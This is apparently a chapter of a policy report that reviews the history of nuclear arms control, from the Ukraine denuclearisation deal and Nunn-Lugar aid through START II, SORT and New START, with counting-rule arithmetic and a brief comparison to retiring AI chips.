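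None of this obliged anyone to defend Ukraine. If a neighbour invaded with conventional forces, the memorandum provided only for consultation, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. American negotiators had intended the promises to be weak. Baker had been willing to repackage existing commitments, mainly from the NPT and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, but not to add new ones, and neither he nor his successors wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. The Americans always used the word "assurance", because "guarantee" suggested the kind of promise the United States makes to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian have one word for both, so before the Moscow signing American officials read into the negotiating record that "guarantee" in those versions of the Trilateral Statement meant "assurance" in the English sense, and the other two delegations confirmed it.

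The bargain looked good for nearly 20 years. In January 2014, Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, written for the Trilateral Statement's twentieth anniversary, called the result "win-win-win". Weeks later Russia seized Crimea and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. In 2019, Pifer wrote with regret about Russia's conduct in *Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the trilateral statement 25 years later*. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* is harsher. It describes the assurances as nice words without "real teeth" and quotes Kravchuk's complaint in 1993 that the Americans were even worse than the Russians because "they do not listen to our arguments".

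Pifer argued in 2011 that Ukraine had chosen well, partly because few people in the early 1990s saw a risk of a major military clash with Russia. The invasions undid that reason, but they did not change what Ukraine could technically have done with the weapons in 1993. Both governments said that launching a missile from Ukraine required orders from the Ukrainian president and from Russian headquarters. Ukraine might have been able to get around the Russian control, but its warheads were ageing and it could not easily replace them. Building a working deterrent would have taken years and a great deal of money, at a time when the economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow opposed the idea. It is therefore far from clear that the weapons Ukraine gave up would have protected it in 2014. It is much clearer that Ukraine traded its bargaining chip for security promises that Russia broke,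 and any government that receives a similar offer will probably be aware of this.

### Cooperative Threat Reduction

The American money in the Trilateral Statement came from a programme that predated the Lisbon Protocol. In November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). Annual funding grew from $400 million in the Defense Department's budget to about $1.1 billion across three departments, according to Woolf (2008), *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a report for Congress. By 2003 Congress had authorised more than $6.4 billion in total, according to GAO, its audit office. The larger sums cover much more than missiles, including work on chemical and biological weapons.

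The Pentagon supplied equipment and paid contractors rather than giving Ukraine cash. With this help, Ukraine emptied and destroyed its silos and cut up its bombers. The United States at first refused to provide any aid until the Rada had ratified the Lisbon Protocol. In June 1993 it offered to start as soon as Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles, which Ukraine did that summer.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) has the programme's official totals as of 31 May 2013. The table leaves out chemical and biological work.

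| Item | Stock around 1994 | Removed or destroyed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| ICBMs | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| ICBM silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Heavy bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| SLBM launchers | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| SLBMs | 936 | 695 | 748 |
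| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

These figures record what was done with American help, but Russia might have destroyed some of the same weapons without it. Deactivated warheads also have not necessarily been destroyed.

The programme's results were harder to check where Russian secrecy was strictest. The United States was paying at least $185 million for a facility in Russia to store material from dismantled weapons. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) found that construction had begun before the two governments agreed on how Americans could observe the facility's use.

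The work in Russia depended on a 1992 "umbrella agreement" that set the legal terms for American staff and contractors, including protection from taxes and liability. It expired in June 2013, and Russia declined to renew it on the old terms. A narrower arrangement preserved some cooperation on nuclear security, but American help with dismantling Russian missiles, submarines and bombers ended with most of the targets for 2018 unmet.

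### Buying the uranium

START I did not require either side to destroy the warheads it took off missiles, but the United States gave Russia a commercial reason to do so. In February 1993 the two governments agreed that Russia would extract 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads, dilute it, and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. The deal, often called "Megatons to Megawatts", is one precedent for paying owners to retire AI chips.

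The uranium in a bomb and in a reactor differs in its share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235 and reactor fuel is usually under 5 percent. One ton of weapons uranium contains 0.9 tons of the isotope, which is enough for

0.9 ÷ 0.045 = 20 tons of fuel at 4.5 percent,

or somewhat more, because the uranium used for dilution contains a little of the isotope too. Diluted fuel is useless in a bomb unless someone enriches it again.

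The sale also helped with Ukraine. American officials told Moscow that the deal could go ahead only if Ukraine received fair compensation for the uranium from warheads on its territory. They treated the $60 million advanced in 1994 as an early payment under the contract. Russia finished delivering all 500 tons in 2013, a few months after the umbrella agreement expired.

### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

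Critics objected that aid in kind still saves the recipient money. If Russia had to scrap a submarine anyway and the United States paid for the work, Russia could spend the savings on a new missile. The 1991 law had tried to deal with this by requiring the president to certify that a recipient was forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003), some members of Congress later wanted to link the aid more tightly to Russia's military and foreign policy. Others replied that Russia would then do without the money, keep its old weapons and continue the policies Congress disliked. The House debated such conditions at length for the 1997 budget, but the final law left them out.

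Supplying equipment instead of cash makes theft harder, but it doesn't answer the critics, because free demolition can save Russia money just as a cheque would. The aid freed Russian money only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the work itself. Even then, the amount was at most a few hundred million dollars a year in the early period, divided among four countries. If Russia would not have paid, the aid eliminated weapons that would otherwise have remained.

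In October 1994 GAO concluded that Russia could meet its START I obligations without American help and that CTR officials appeared to have overstated the programme's likely effect there. That finding supports the critics on treaty-mandated cuts in Russia. Their criticism hardly applies to Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were giving up all their nuclear weapons and had none to modernize. GAO judged the planned aid to those two countries to be crucial.

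### START I's deadlines without the money

GAO's judgement about Russia seems right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996) reported that Russia kept up its required reductions through a year of a hard-fought election and Yeltsin's health crisis. Some American aid was arriving by then and may have helped, but this record suggests that the government gave the work priority.

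But Russia was only one of four states under the shared ceiling. Because empty silos still counted under START I, sending the warheads to Russia would not have been enough. Suppose that Ukraine and Kazakhstan had shipped every warhead but had never found the money for demolition. Their silos would still have counted as

130 × 6 + 46 × 10 + 104 × 10 = 2,280 warheads.

They and the 5,518 that Russia declared in December 2001 add up to 7,798, well above the ceiling. Kazakhstan's empty silos would also have counted as 104 of the 154 heavy ICBMs that the four states could keep together.

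Russia could have made up the difference by cutting more of its own forces or by paying its neighbours' demolition costs, but it had shown little wish to pay those costs. Pifer notes that Moscow had insisted the warheads in Ukraine were not Ukrainian property but had accepted that the missiles and silos were, which spared Russia the cost of destroying them. On these numbers, the four states would probably have missed the last deadline without outside money, even though Russia could have met its own share.

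The money probably mattered most before any deadline applied. In November 1993 the Rada made foreign aid a condition for exchanging ratification documents, and under the Lisbon Protocol START I could not enter into force without that exchange. The Rada may have been bluffing, since the missiles were ageing and Ukraine badly wanted good relations with the West. Even so, $175 million was a small price for avoiding the risk that the Rada would hold up the treaty.

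## From START II to SORT: a failed step and a loose one, 1992 to 2009

Washington and Moscow agreed on further cuts while Ukraine was still bargaining over START I. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin settled the outline of START II on 17 June 1992, less than a month after the Lisbon Protocol, and signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993. START I had taken nine years to negotiate, but the two sides turned the START II outline into a treaty in under seven months, partly because they reused START I's definitions and inspections. Hopes were also high. According to the foreword to Pikayev's *Rise and Fall of START II* (1999), Yeltsin called it "the treaty of hope", at a time when Russia expected Western trade and investment to grow as the arsenals shrank.

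### The ban on land-based MIRVs

START II would have lowered the ceilings in two phases. In a 1997 protocol, the two governments postponed the deadlines for both phases but did not change the ceilings.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | Seven years after START I took effect (5 December 2001) | 1 January 2003 |
| Deadline under the 1997 protocol | 31 December 2004 | 31 December 2007 |
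| All warheads | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| Warheads on SLBMs | 2,160 | 1,750 |
| Warheads on ICBMs with MIRVs | 1,200 | 0 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

The text, reproduced in NTI's *START II Treaty*, gives the final ceiling as a range of 3,000 to 3,500. Each side could choose to go below 3,000, so only the 3,500 figure was a limit. The treaty also dropped START I's discount for bombers and counted each one at the number of weapons it was equipped to carry.

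For the United States, the two zeros were the main achievement. In the message printed in the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), Bush told senators that the treaty would "put an end to the most dangerous weapons of the Cold War". The United States would also give up little under the ban, because most of its missile warheads were on submarines, where MIRVs stayed legal. It would lose its 50 Peacekeepers and keep its Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each instead of three.

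Russia had most of its warheads on missiles that the treaty banned. It would have to destroy every SS-18. It could reuse 90 of the SS-18 silos for a small single-warhead missile, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fixing a ring near the top that was too narrow for an SS-18. It could also keep 105 of its 170 SS-19s if it cut each from six warheads to one, which would reduce the total on SS-19s from 1,020 to 105.

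Staying under a ceiling normally costs nothing, but START II would have been expensive for Russia. Russian politicians wanted to match the United States, and after giving up its MIRVs Russia could reach 3,500 warheads only by building new missiles. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of the Duma (the lower house of the Russian parliament), said in 1996 that this would take 500 to 700 more single-warhead missiles and cost $40 billion to $50 billion. Rokhlin opposed the treaty, so his figure may be high, but Russia did have a production problem. It planned to build up to 30 a year of its new missile, the SS-27. At that rate 500 missiles would take almost 17 years, and in practice Russia added fewer than ten a year. *Russian Nuclear Forces in Ten Years with and without START II* (1999) estimated that Russia could deploy about 1,300 warheads in 2008 under the treaty, little more than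 a third of the ceiling.

START II did not oblige Russia to match the American total, and 1,300 warheads would still have been a very large arsenal. Rokhlin's estimate was therefore of the cost of matching the United States, not of complying with the treaty. Compliance would also have cost money, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, Russian defence experts said that their country could not afford even to dismantle its land-based MIRVs.

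Russian critics also objected to the downloading rules. Apart from the exception for 105 SS-19s, a side could take at most four warheads off a missile. A Minuteman III with three could come down to one and survive, while an SS-18 with ten could not. Two of these critics calculated that the United States could keep about 2,000 warheads in storage, ready to go back on the missiles they had come from. The force that the Pentagon planned in 1994 supports their figure. It had 500 Minuteman IIIs downloaded from three warheads to one and 336 Trident missiles downloaded from eight to five:

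500 × 2 + 336 × 3 = 2,008 warheads removed.

START II made it easier to put them back, because it dropped START I's rule on replacing the platform that held them.

### Seven years in the Duma

Yeltsin sent START II to the Duma in 1995, and the U.S. Senate approved the treaty in January 1996, but the Duma did not vote on it until April 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes the arguments during the delay.

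Many of the treaty's supporters in the Duma conceded that it favoured the United States. But they argued that Russia's old missiles were wearing out anyway, so the treaty's main effect would be to bring American forces down too. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the international affairs committee, warned that without ratification the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads.

Opponents thought Russia could match the United States more cheaply by keeping its MIRVs. It could extend the life of the SS-18s and put three warheads on each new SS-27. Ten years of production at 30 missiles a year would then yield 900 warheads instead of 300. They also saw MIRVs as the cheapest way to get through an American missile shield. Yuri Maslyukov, a Communist, said Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010 and that even a limited shield could then put its ability to retaliate in doubt. Others pointed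 to NATO's plans to admit countries in Central and Eastern Europe, which would bring the alliance's forces closer while Russia's conventional army was weak.

The deadline was also becoming a problem. START I's deadlines ran from the date it entered into force, but START II's final deadline was a fixed calendar date, chosen on the assumption that the treaty would take effect in 1993. Each year the Duma delayed left one less year for dismantling, which gave deputies another reason to vote no.

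Presidents Bill Clinton and Yeltsin tried to address these complaints at Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to extend the final deadline by five years, to the end of 2007. By then many of the Russian missiles would have reached the end of their service lives anyway, so Yeltsin's officials could argue that the treaty added nothing to the cost of scrapping them. In return, both sides would deactivate by the end of 2003 the missiles and bombers due for elimination, either by removing their warheads or in some other agreed way.

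The presidents also agreed on a framework for START III with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, which would have made parity much cheaper for Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Russian Strategic Arms Control Agenda*, the framework went further than earlier treaties. It called for measures to make warhead stocks visible and to destroy warheads, and it would have replaced the START treaties' fixed 15-year term with unlimited duration.

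But negotiations on START III were to begin only once START II was in force. Deputies would have to accept the ban on MIRVs first and trust the United States to negotiate the lower ceiling afterwards, when it would have less reason to. The letters the two foreign ministers exchanged when they signed the protocol in September 1997 show how little Russia had been promised. Yevgeny Primakov wrote that Russia expected START III to be in force "well in advance" of the 2003 deactivation deadline. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign START II Accords; Yeltsin Pushes for Treaty*, Madeleine Albright's letter merely took note of this.

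The Duma was slow to take up START II. In a briefing recorded by the Carnegie Endowment (1997), Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of the defence committee, said that the Helsinki agreements had not been received especially well. He considered it good news that budget fights had stopped anyone from thinking about START II. In the spring of 1998, Yeltsin forced the deputies to accept his choice of prime minister, and many of them retaliated by ignoring his other priorities. Fewer than 50 deputies came to a briefing on the treaty that June, although the organisers had expected more than 150. The Duma then put off the debate in December 1998, first because it had no law on financing the nuclear forces and then because of American and British air strikes on Iraq. It scheduled a vote for April 1999 but cancelled it when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

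Several of these delays had nothing to do with START II's terms, but a more popular treaty would probably have passed between crises. In March 2003 the Duma postponed its vote on SORT because of the American invasion of Iraq, and it approved the treaty two months later. Unlike START II, SORT didn't ban MIRVs. But Vladimir Putin also had much firmer support in the Duma than Yeltsin ever did, so the comparison doesn't settle how much the ban mattered.

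Putin made START II a priority after he became president, and the Duma approved it on 14 April 2000, with conditions. Russia would not exchange ratification documents until the United States had approved several 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty, including one distinguishing permitted from restricted defences. Russia also reserved the right to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, or if NATO put nuclear weapons in its new member states.

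### The end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each side one defensive site with no more than 100 interceptors. The American site was in North Dakota. By 1999 the Clinton administration was considering one in Alaska to stop a small attack by a country that had only recently acquired long-range missiles, and it asked Russia to amend the treaty. Russia refused. Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, partly because he feared that senators would reject them and use the occasion to attack the ABM Treaty. Without Senate approval of the agreements, Russia's condition could not be met and START II could not take effect.

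President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

The American withdrawal was formally the cause of START II's end, but both governments had largely given up on the treaty by then. J. D. Crouch, an American assistant secretary of defence, had said in January that the United States had "moved beyond" it, and the two presidents had signed its replacement three weeks before the withdrawal. Some Russian commentators welcomed the end of START II because Russia could now keep its MIRVs. In July 2009 Russia still had 104 SS-18s and 120 SS-19s. START II would have eliminated all of these except 105 SS-19s, which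 it would have cut to a single warhead each.

### An announcement becomes a treaty

The new treaty began as a unilateral American decision. On 13 November 2001, with Putin beside him in Washington, Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. The Pentagon had just finished reviewing how many warheads it needed. Bush said the two countries did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions". He offered to put the promise in writing, but thought a handshake would be enough.

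Putin replied that Russia would try to respond in kind, and he had already spoken of going down to 1,500 warheads. But he wanted a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, a detailed history of SORT, gives several reasons. Russia's forces were going to shrink for lack of money, and a treaty would commit the United States to shrink its forces too. It would also bind Bush's successors. And it would show Putin's critics at home, who disliked his support for the American war on terrorism, that Washington still treated Russia as an equal in arms control.

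Russia also wanted the cuts to be hard to undo. It proposed START-style counting rules and the destruction of both surplus warheads and the missiles and bombers that had carried them. The United States refused because it wanted to be able to put warheads back. START-style rules also didn't fit its plans, since two of its missile submarines would be in overhaul at any time and many of its bombers had conventional missions. If the treaty had counted every warhead these submarines and bombers could carry, the planned American force would have come to nearly 4,000 warheads instead of 2,200.

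The Bush administration was divided over whether to sign anything binding. Pentagon officials resisted, and Under Secretary of Defense Douglas Feith told senators that it was not prudent "to set in stone" American nuclear capabilities. Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured a binding agreement because he thought it would help Putin at home. In March 2002 Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, a Democrat and a Republican, insisted in a letter that any such agreement come to the Senate as a treaty. Russia dropped its demands on counting and elimination in early May, and Bush announced the deal on 13 May. It was legally binding, as Russia had wanted, but nearly all of its terms were those the United States had sought.

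The two sides could not agree on a title for SORT. The United States reportedly did not want "arms" named as the thing being reduced, since that might imply that weapons would be destroyed. The English title therefore refers only to "strategic offensive reductions", while the Russian title refers to reducing strategic offensive "potentials".

### SORT's five articles

Bush and Putin signed SORT in Moscow on 24 May 2002. It has five short articles.

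The only limit is in Article I, which requires each side to reduce its strategic nuclear warheads so that by 31 December 2012 the total "does not exceed 1700-2200". As with START II's range, only the upper number constrained anyone. Instead of setting a counting rule, the article refers to statements Bush and Putin made in November and December 2001, which in effect let each government count in its own way. It also gives each side complete freedom to mix, letting it decide the composition and structure of its forces with no ceiling on delivery vehicles.

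Article II of SORT says that START I remains in force. This kept the treaties separate, so SORT's looser approach did not weaken START I's rules. SORT had no inspections of its own and relied entirely on those under START I. Article III set up a joint commission to meet at least twice a year.

Under Article IV, the treaty was to run until 31 December 2012, the same day as the deadline for the cuts. There were no intermediate ceilings, so either side could stop reducing, or add warheads, at any point before then. The ceiling would therefore have applied for a single day, unless the parties extended the treaty. Article IV also let either side withdraw without giving a reason, on three months' notice, half of what START I required. A government that gave notice in September 2012 could have left before the limit applied.

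American negotiators had originally asked for even more flexibility, proposing a 45-day notice period and a right to exceed the limit temporarily if world events warranted it. They could drop the second proposal because the treaty set no intermediate ceilings and so already allowed this.

Article V provides for registration at the United Nations.

In the event, SORT's ceiling never applied at all. New START replaced the treaty on 5 February 2011, almost 23 months before the deadline.

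### The Senate debate

The Senate approved SORT on 6 March 2003 by 95 votes to 0. Republicans praised it for leaving the United States free to structure its own forces. Many Democrats supported it as a sign that arms control had not ended and hoped that deeper cuts would follow.

The administration argued that flexibility would let the United States return warheads from storage without breaking a treaty if relations with Russia worsened or a new threat appeared. Flexibility also saved money. To remove a missile launcher from the count under START I, a country had to blow up a silo or cut the launch tubes out of a submarine, and the Navy was converting four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons. Officials added that no earlier treaty had required either side to destroy warheads, so SORT was no looser than START I in that respect.

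That last argument was accurate about warheads but left out launchers. START I made each side destroy many launchers, and a stored warhead is much less of a threat without one. Under SORT the United States could keep the warheads and most of the missiles they came from. Russian critics complained that this was lopsided, since Russia would have to scrap its old missiles for lack of money whatever the treaty allowed.

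American critics also faulted the treaty for setting no timetable and having no verification of its own. Biden, who supported ratification, wrote in the Washington Post that the United States did not want Russia to keep excess warheads or missiles, because stored warheads might be stolen or sold to terrorists. He also regretted the loss of the ban on land-based MIRVs, because Russia could keep such missiles on high alert for fear of losing them to a first strike, which would increase the risk of an accidental launch.

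On verification, Powell answered that START I's inspections would continue until December 2009, and that the American staff and contractors helping Russia dismantle weapons would also learn a good deal. This was reasonable for SORT's first six years, but it did not cover the last three, which included the deadline.

Some senators proposed amendments to the resolution of ratification, but all of them failed after Biden and Richard Lugar, the senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee, said they would accept none. The resolution required the president to report every year on both sides' forces and planned reductions. It also encouraged him, without binding him, to finish the American cuts before 2012. An annual report is a weak substitute for an intermediate ceiling, since the Senate can learn from it that a country is falling behind, but nobody gains a legal ground for complaint. The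 Duma approved the treaty on 14 May 2003, and SORT took effect on 1 June.

### Reaching the range

The United States entered SORT's range more than three years early. In mid-2009 the State Department reported 2,126 operationally deployed strategic US warheads. In July of that year the same force counted as 5,916 warheads under START I. Part of the difference arose because 50 emptied Peacekeeper silos and four converted submarines that had kept their launch tubes still counted under START I.

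Russia's date is harder to determine, because SORT did not require either side to declare its total. The State Department's annual reports described both countries as on course to finish well before 2012. The independent estimate of 2,822 Russian warheads for July 2009 is 622 above the upper limit, but it includes submarines in overhaul, which the American method left out. Russia may already have been inside the range that summer or may still have had several hundred warheads to remove, depending on the counting method, which SORT did not specify.

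START I's inspections could only partly verify SORT's limits. They still tracked each side's missiles, submarines and bombers. But SORT depended on the actual number of warheads on each missile, and the inspections checked only that this number was no higher than the one START I assigned. For example, the U.S. Navy covered the warheads on its Trident missiles with a shield during inspections to protect design secrets. The shield had eight spaces, so a Russian inspector could confirm there was no ninth warhead but could not see which of the eight spaces were empty.

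American intelligence agencies reportedly told the administration that Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above 2,200 without being caught. That would not have changed the military balance much, but it was a large margin of error for a limit of that size. The two governments had agreed at the Moscow summit to keep discussing extra transparency measures, but they did not return to the subject until 2006, when they began to consider what should replace START I.

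Russia wanted a full new treaty with definitions and counting rules. The Bush administration offered only to continue some of the monitoring, and the two sides had not agreed when it left office in January 2009. START I expired that December. For the next 14 months, until New START took effect, SORT was the only treaty limiting the two countries' strategic warheads, and neither side had a legal right to inspect the other's.

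## New START: lower ceilings and freedom to mix, 2009 to 2010

### Eight months to replace START I

Barack Obama became president in January 2009, less than 11 months before START I was due to expire. On 1 April he met Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, in London, and they agreed to negotiate a replacement. They instructed their negotiators to cover strategic offensive arms and set limits below SORT's. As the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains, that wording left out missile defences, shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage, any of which could have taken years to argue about.

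Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, had about eight months to reach an agreement. START I had taken nine years and six chief negotiators, according to *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (Brooks 2021), a review of her memoir. Linton Brooks, the last of the six, thinks the American government had lost most of its skill at negotiating such treaties by 2009. He faults the White House for never giving Gottemoeller the rank of ambassador, which would have shown the Russians that she could speak for her government.

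In July the presidents met in Moscow and agreed on ranges for the new limits. The White House's *Joint Understanding* (2009) gives them as 1,500 to 1,675 warheads and 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles, to apply seven years after the treaty took effect. The warhead range was narrow, but the range for delivery vehicles was so wide that it settled little. BASIC's *START follow-on* (2009) reported that in January 2009 the United States had 1,198 delivery vehicles under START I's rules and Russia had 814. A ceiling of 1,100 would have required no Russian cuts, while one of 500 would have cut the American total by more than half.

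Many of the American launchers in that count were empty. According to Collina's *START Stalls; Talks Continue*, the United States actually deployed a little over 800 delivery vehicles and wanted a ceiling of about 800. Russia had about 620 in use and wanted about 550. Presidents and foreign ministers had settled the main limits for START I, but this time the delegations had to do it, and the Russians seemed to be stalling. Gottemoeller asked Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to come to Geneva and meet his Russian counterpart. They decided nothing, but Brooks credits the meeting with getting the Russians to work seriously on the numbers.

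START I expired on 5 December 2009 with no successor ready. The day before, the two governments had promised to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty", but inspections stopped. New START took effect 14 months later and did not allow inspections until 60 days after that, so there were none for about 16 months.

Gottemoeller still thinks the deadline helped. In a 2021 talk at Chatham House, a research institute in London, she said Medvedev had accepted the date too, which made it harder for his officials to drag out the talks. At Stanford University she called the early pressure "absolutely vital", according to Stanford FSI's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*. The deadline didn't prevent Russia from withdrawing important compromises in November 2009, and the presidents signed four months late, but a year was still very fast for a treaty of this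 kind. The narrow instructions probably helped as much as the deadline.

### What the two sides traded

At the end of 2009 the main dispute was over telemetry from missile tests, which START I had required both sides to share. Russia was testing new missiles while the United States was rebuilding old ones, so the Russians complained that they would share much more data than they received. On 29 December Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, suggested that the United States hand over information about its missile defences in return, but the State Department refused the same day.

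Mullen and James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, flew to Moscow in January, and on the 27th the two presidents approved a deal in principle. Collina's *New START Near "Finish Line," Timing Unclear* cites sources who said the leaders had compromised on telemetry. Under the treaty, the two sides can exchange data on up to five launches a year, by mutual agreement and in equal amounts, but in practice they exchanged data on one. The United States lost less than this suggests, because New START's limits do not rely on telemetry, as START I's throw-weight limit and counting rules did. Oliker (2022), in *Negotiators, Take Heed*, notes that senior members of Congress wanted the data anyway.

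Russia also wanted to end START I's special rules for mobile ICBMs, which in practice restricted only Russia. The United States gave up the sublimit on mobile ICBM warheads, the cap on spare mobile missiles and the monitors at the Votkinsk plant. It had less to fear from hidden missiles than in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built dozens a year, and it now accepted that mobile missiles could be stabilizing. In place of the monitors, Russia would give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. Both sides also extended unique identifiers from mobile ICBMs to every missile and bomber under the treaty. Mullen helped win Russian approval for this change in Moscow.

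The United States mostly got its way on conventional warheads. Russia wanted to ban them from long-range missiles, partly because no one could tell what a missile in flight was carrying. The United States refused, but agreed that every conventional warhead on a treaty-limited missile would count toward the 1,550-warhead limit.

### Missile defence in the preamble

The London instructions excluded missile defence, but the Russian delegation kept raising it. Gottemoeller's colleagues told her she should show some anger, so one day she shouted at the Russians, and she did so again in November when they withdrew their compromises. Her counterpart, Anatoly Antonov, may remember this differently. After July the Russians had some basis for persisting, because Obama and Medvedev had agreed at the Moscow summit that the treaty would contain a provision on the relationship between offensive and defensive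 arms.

The argument went on until shortly before the signing. In a February 2010 phone call, Obama told Medvedev he would rather lose the treaty than accept the Russian position, according to press accounts relayed in Ploughshares' *Obama intervened often in START negotiations*.

The compromise was a paragraph in the preamble to the *New START Treaty*. It recognises that offensive and defensive arms are related and that this relationship will matter more as the two sides cut their offensive arms. It then states that "current strategic defensive arms do not undermine the viability and effectiveness" of either side's offensive forces. This wording let both governments claim success. The Americans could point out that the paragraph limited nothing, and the Russians could argue from the word "current" that future defences might undermine their forces.

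Each government also issued its own statement at the signing. Russia said the treaty could work only if the United States did not develop its missile defences "quantitatively or qualitatively". If better American defences threatened its nuclear forces, Russia would treat that as one of the "extraordinary events" that allow a party to withdraw. The United States said it would go on improving its defences against limited attacks. Neither statement bound the other side. But the treaty lets each party judge for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred, so Russia could have withdrawn on these grounds with three months' notice even without its statement.

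The Obama administration pointed out that Moscow had made a similar threat when it signed START I, but had stayed in that treaty after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia did, however, abandon START II then. It seems to have kept the treaty it found useful and used the American withdrawal to drop the one it disliked, which suggests that its warning in 2010 was a poor guide to what it would do.

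The treaty's one binding rule on missile defence bars both sides from putting interceptors in silos or submarine tubes built for long-range missiles, or putting such missiles in interceptor launchers. Russia had worried that the United States could convert silos for interceptors and later switch them back. It accepted an exemption for five silos in California that the United States had already converted, in exchange for a promise to convert no more. The United States gave up almost nothing by promising this, because building new interceptor silos was cheaper than converting old ones.

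Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. The delegations still had to match the English and Russian texts of the technical annexes, and by then they were tired of each other. The Russian team set out for Moscow to rest, but a volcanic eruption in Iceland closed Geneva's airport before they reached it, and they went back to work after the weekend.

### Why there are two launcher limits

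From seven years after entry into force "and thereafter", Article II limits each side to:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed.

The force that the Pentagon planned in 2014 shows what the last two limits do.

| | Deployed | Deployed and non-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs or their launchers | 400 | 454 |
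| SLBMs or their launchers | 240 | 280 |
| Heavy bombers | 60 | 66 |
| Total | 700 | 800 |

The 54 extra ICBM launchers are 50 empty silos and four test launchers. The 40 extra submarine tubes are on two submarines in overhaul. These launchers can't fire at short notice, and they don't count toward the 700 limit.

With only the 700 limit, though, the United States could have kept hundreds of empty silos and a stored missile for each, since the treaty doesn't limit stored missiles. It could then have left the treaty and reloaded the silos. Under the 800 limit, a side with 700 deployed delivery vehicles can have only 100 spare launchers or bombers. The parties also banned systems designed for rapid reloading, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

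The margin is larger for a side that deploys fewer. In February 2018 Russia had 527 deployed delivery vehicles and a combined total of 779, which left 252 non-deployed. Some were probably in overhaul or awaiting destruction, so 252 overstates how many it could have brought back quickly.

Having two limits may also have made it easier to reach a deal. The United States had asked for about 800 and Russia for about 550. One of the final treaty's limits is 800, but the limit on deployed forces is close to halfway between the two positions.

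### A force of 1,550 that carries more

Under New START's counting rules, a hypothetical force with the delivery vehicles in the Pentagon's plan can reach the warhead ceiling exactly:

- 400 ICBMs with one warhead each: 400
- 130 SLBMs with five each: 650
- 110 SLBMs with four each: 440
- 60 bombers at one each: 60

That makes 1,550. Now suppose that 42 of the bombers can carry 20 cruise missiles each and the other 18 can carry 16 bombs each. Fully loaded, they carry

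42 × 20 + 18 × 16 = 1,128 weapons,

and the force has 1,490 + 1,128 = 2,618. The owner could load every bomber this way without breaking the treaty. Adding a single warhead to one of the missiles would put it over the ceiling.

Real bombers have fewer weapons available. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the United States had about 500 for its bombers in 2010, which would give the force in the example 1,990 weapons, 440 more than the treaty counts.

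The bomber rule also makes the treaty's cuts look larger than they were. The State Department's *Shaping a Common Vision of Security between Russia and the United States* put the new ceiling about 30 percent below SORT's 2,200. A critic writing in New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* replied that a country already near 1,700, the bottom of SORT's range, would have to remove only 150 warheads, and that the bomber rule might mean no real cut at all. The United States was not near 1,700. The Congressional Research Service put its 2010 force at 2,152 warheads, including the 500 for bombers. But if each of its 94 bombers counts as one, the total is

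2,152 − 500 + 94 = 1,746.

The change in counting would have removed 406 warheads from the total, and the United States would have had to take the other 196 off its missiles. The critic was too harsh in his arithmetic for the American force, but he was right to be suspicious of the 30 percent figure.

### The end of sublimits

START I limited particular kinds of weapons as well as totals. SORT dropped all of these sublimits, and New START did not restore them.

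| Limit on | START I | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads | 6,000 | 2,200 | 1,550 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | None | None |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | None | None |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | None | None |
| Throw-weight | 3,600 metric tons | None | None |

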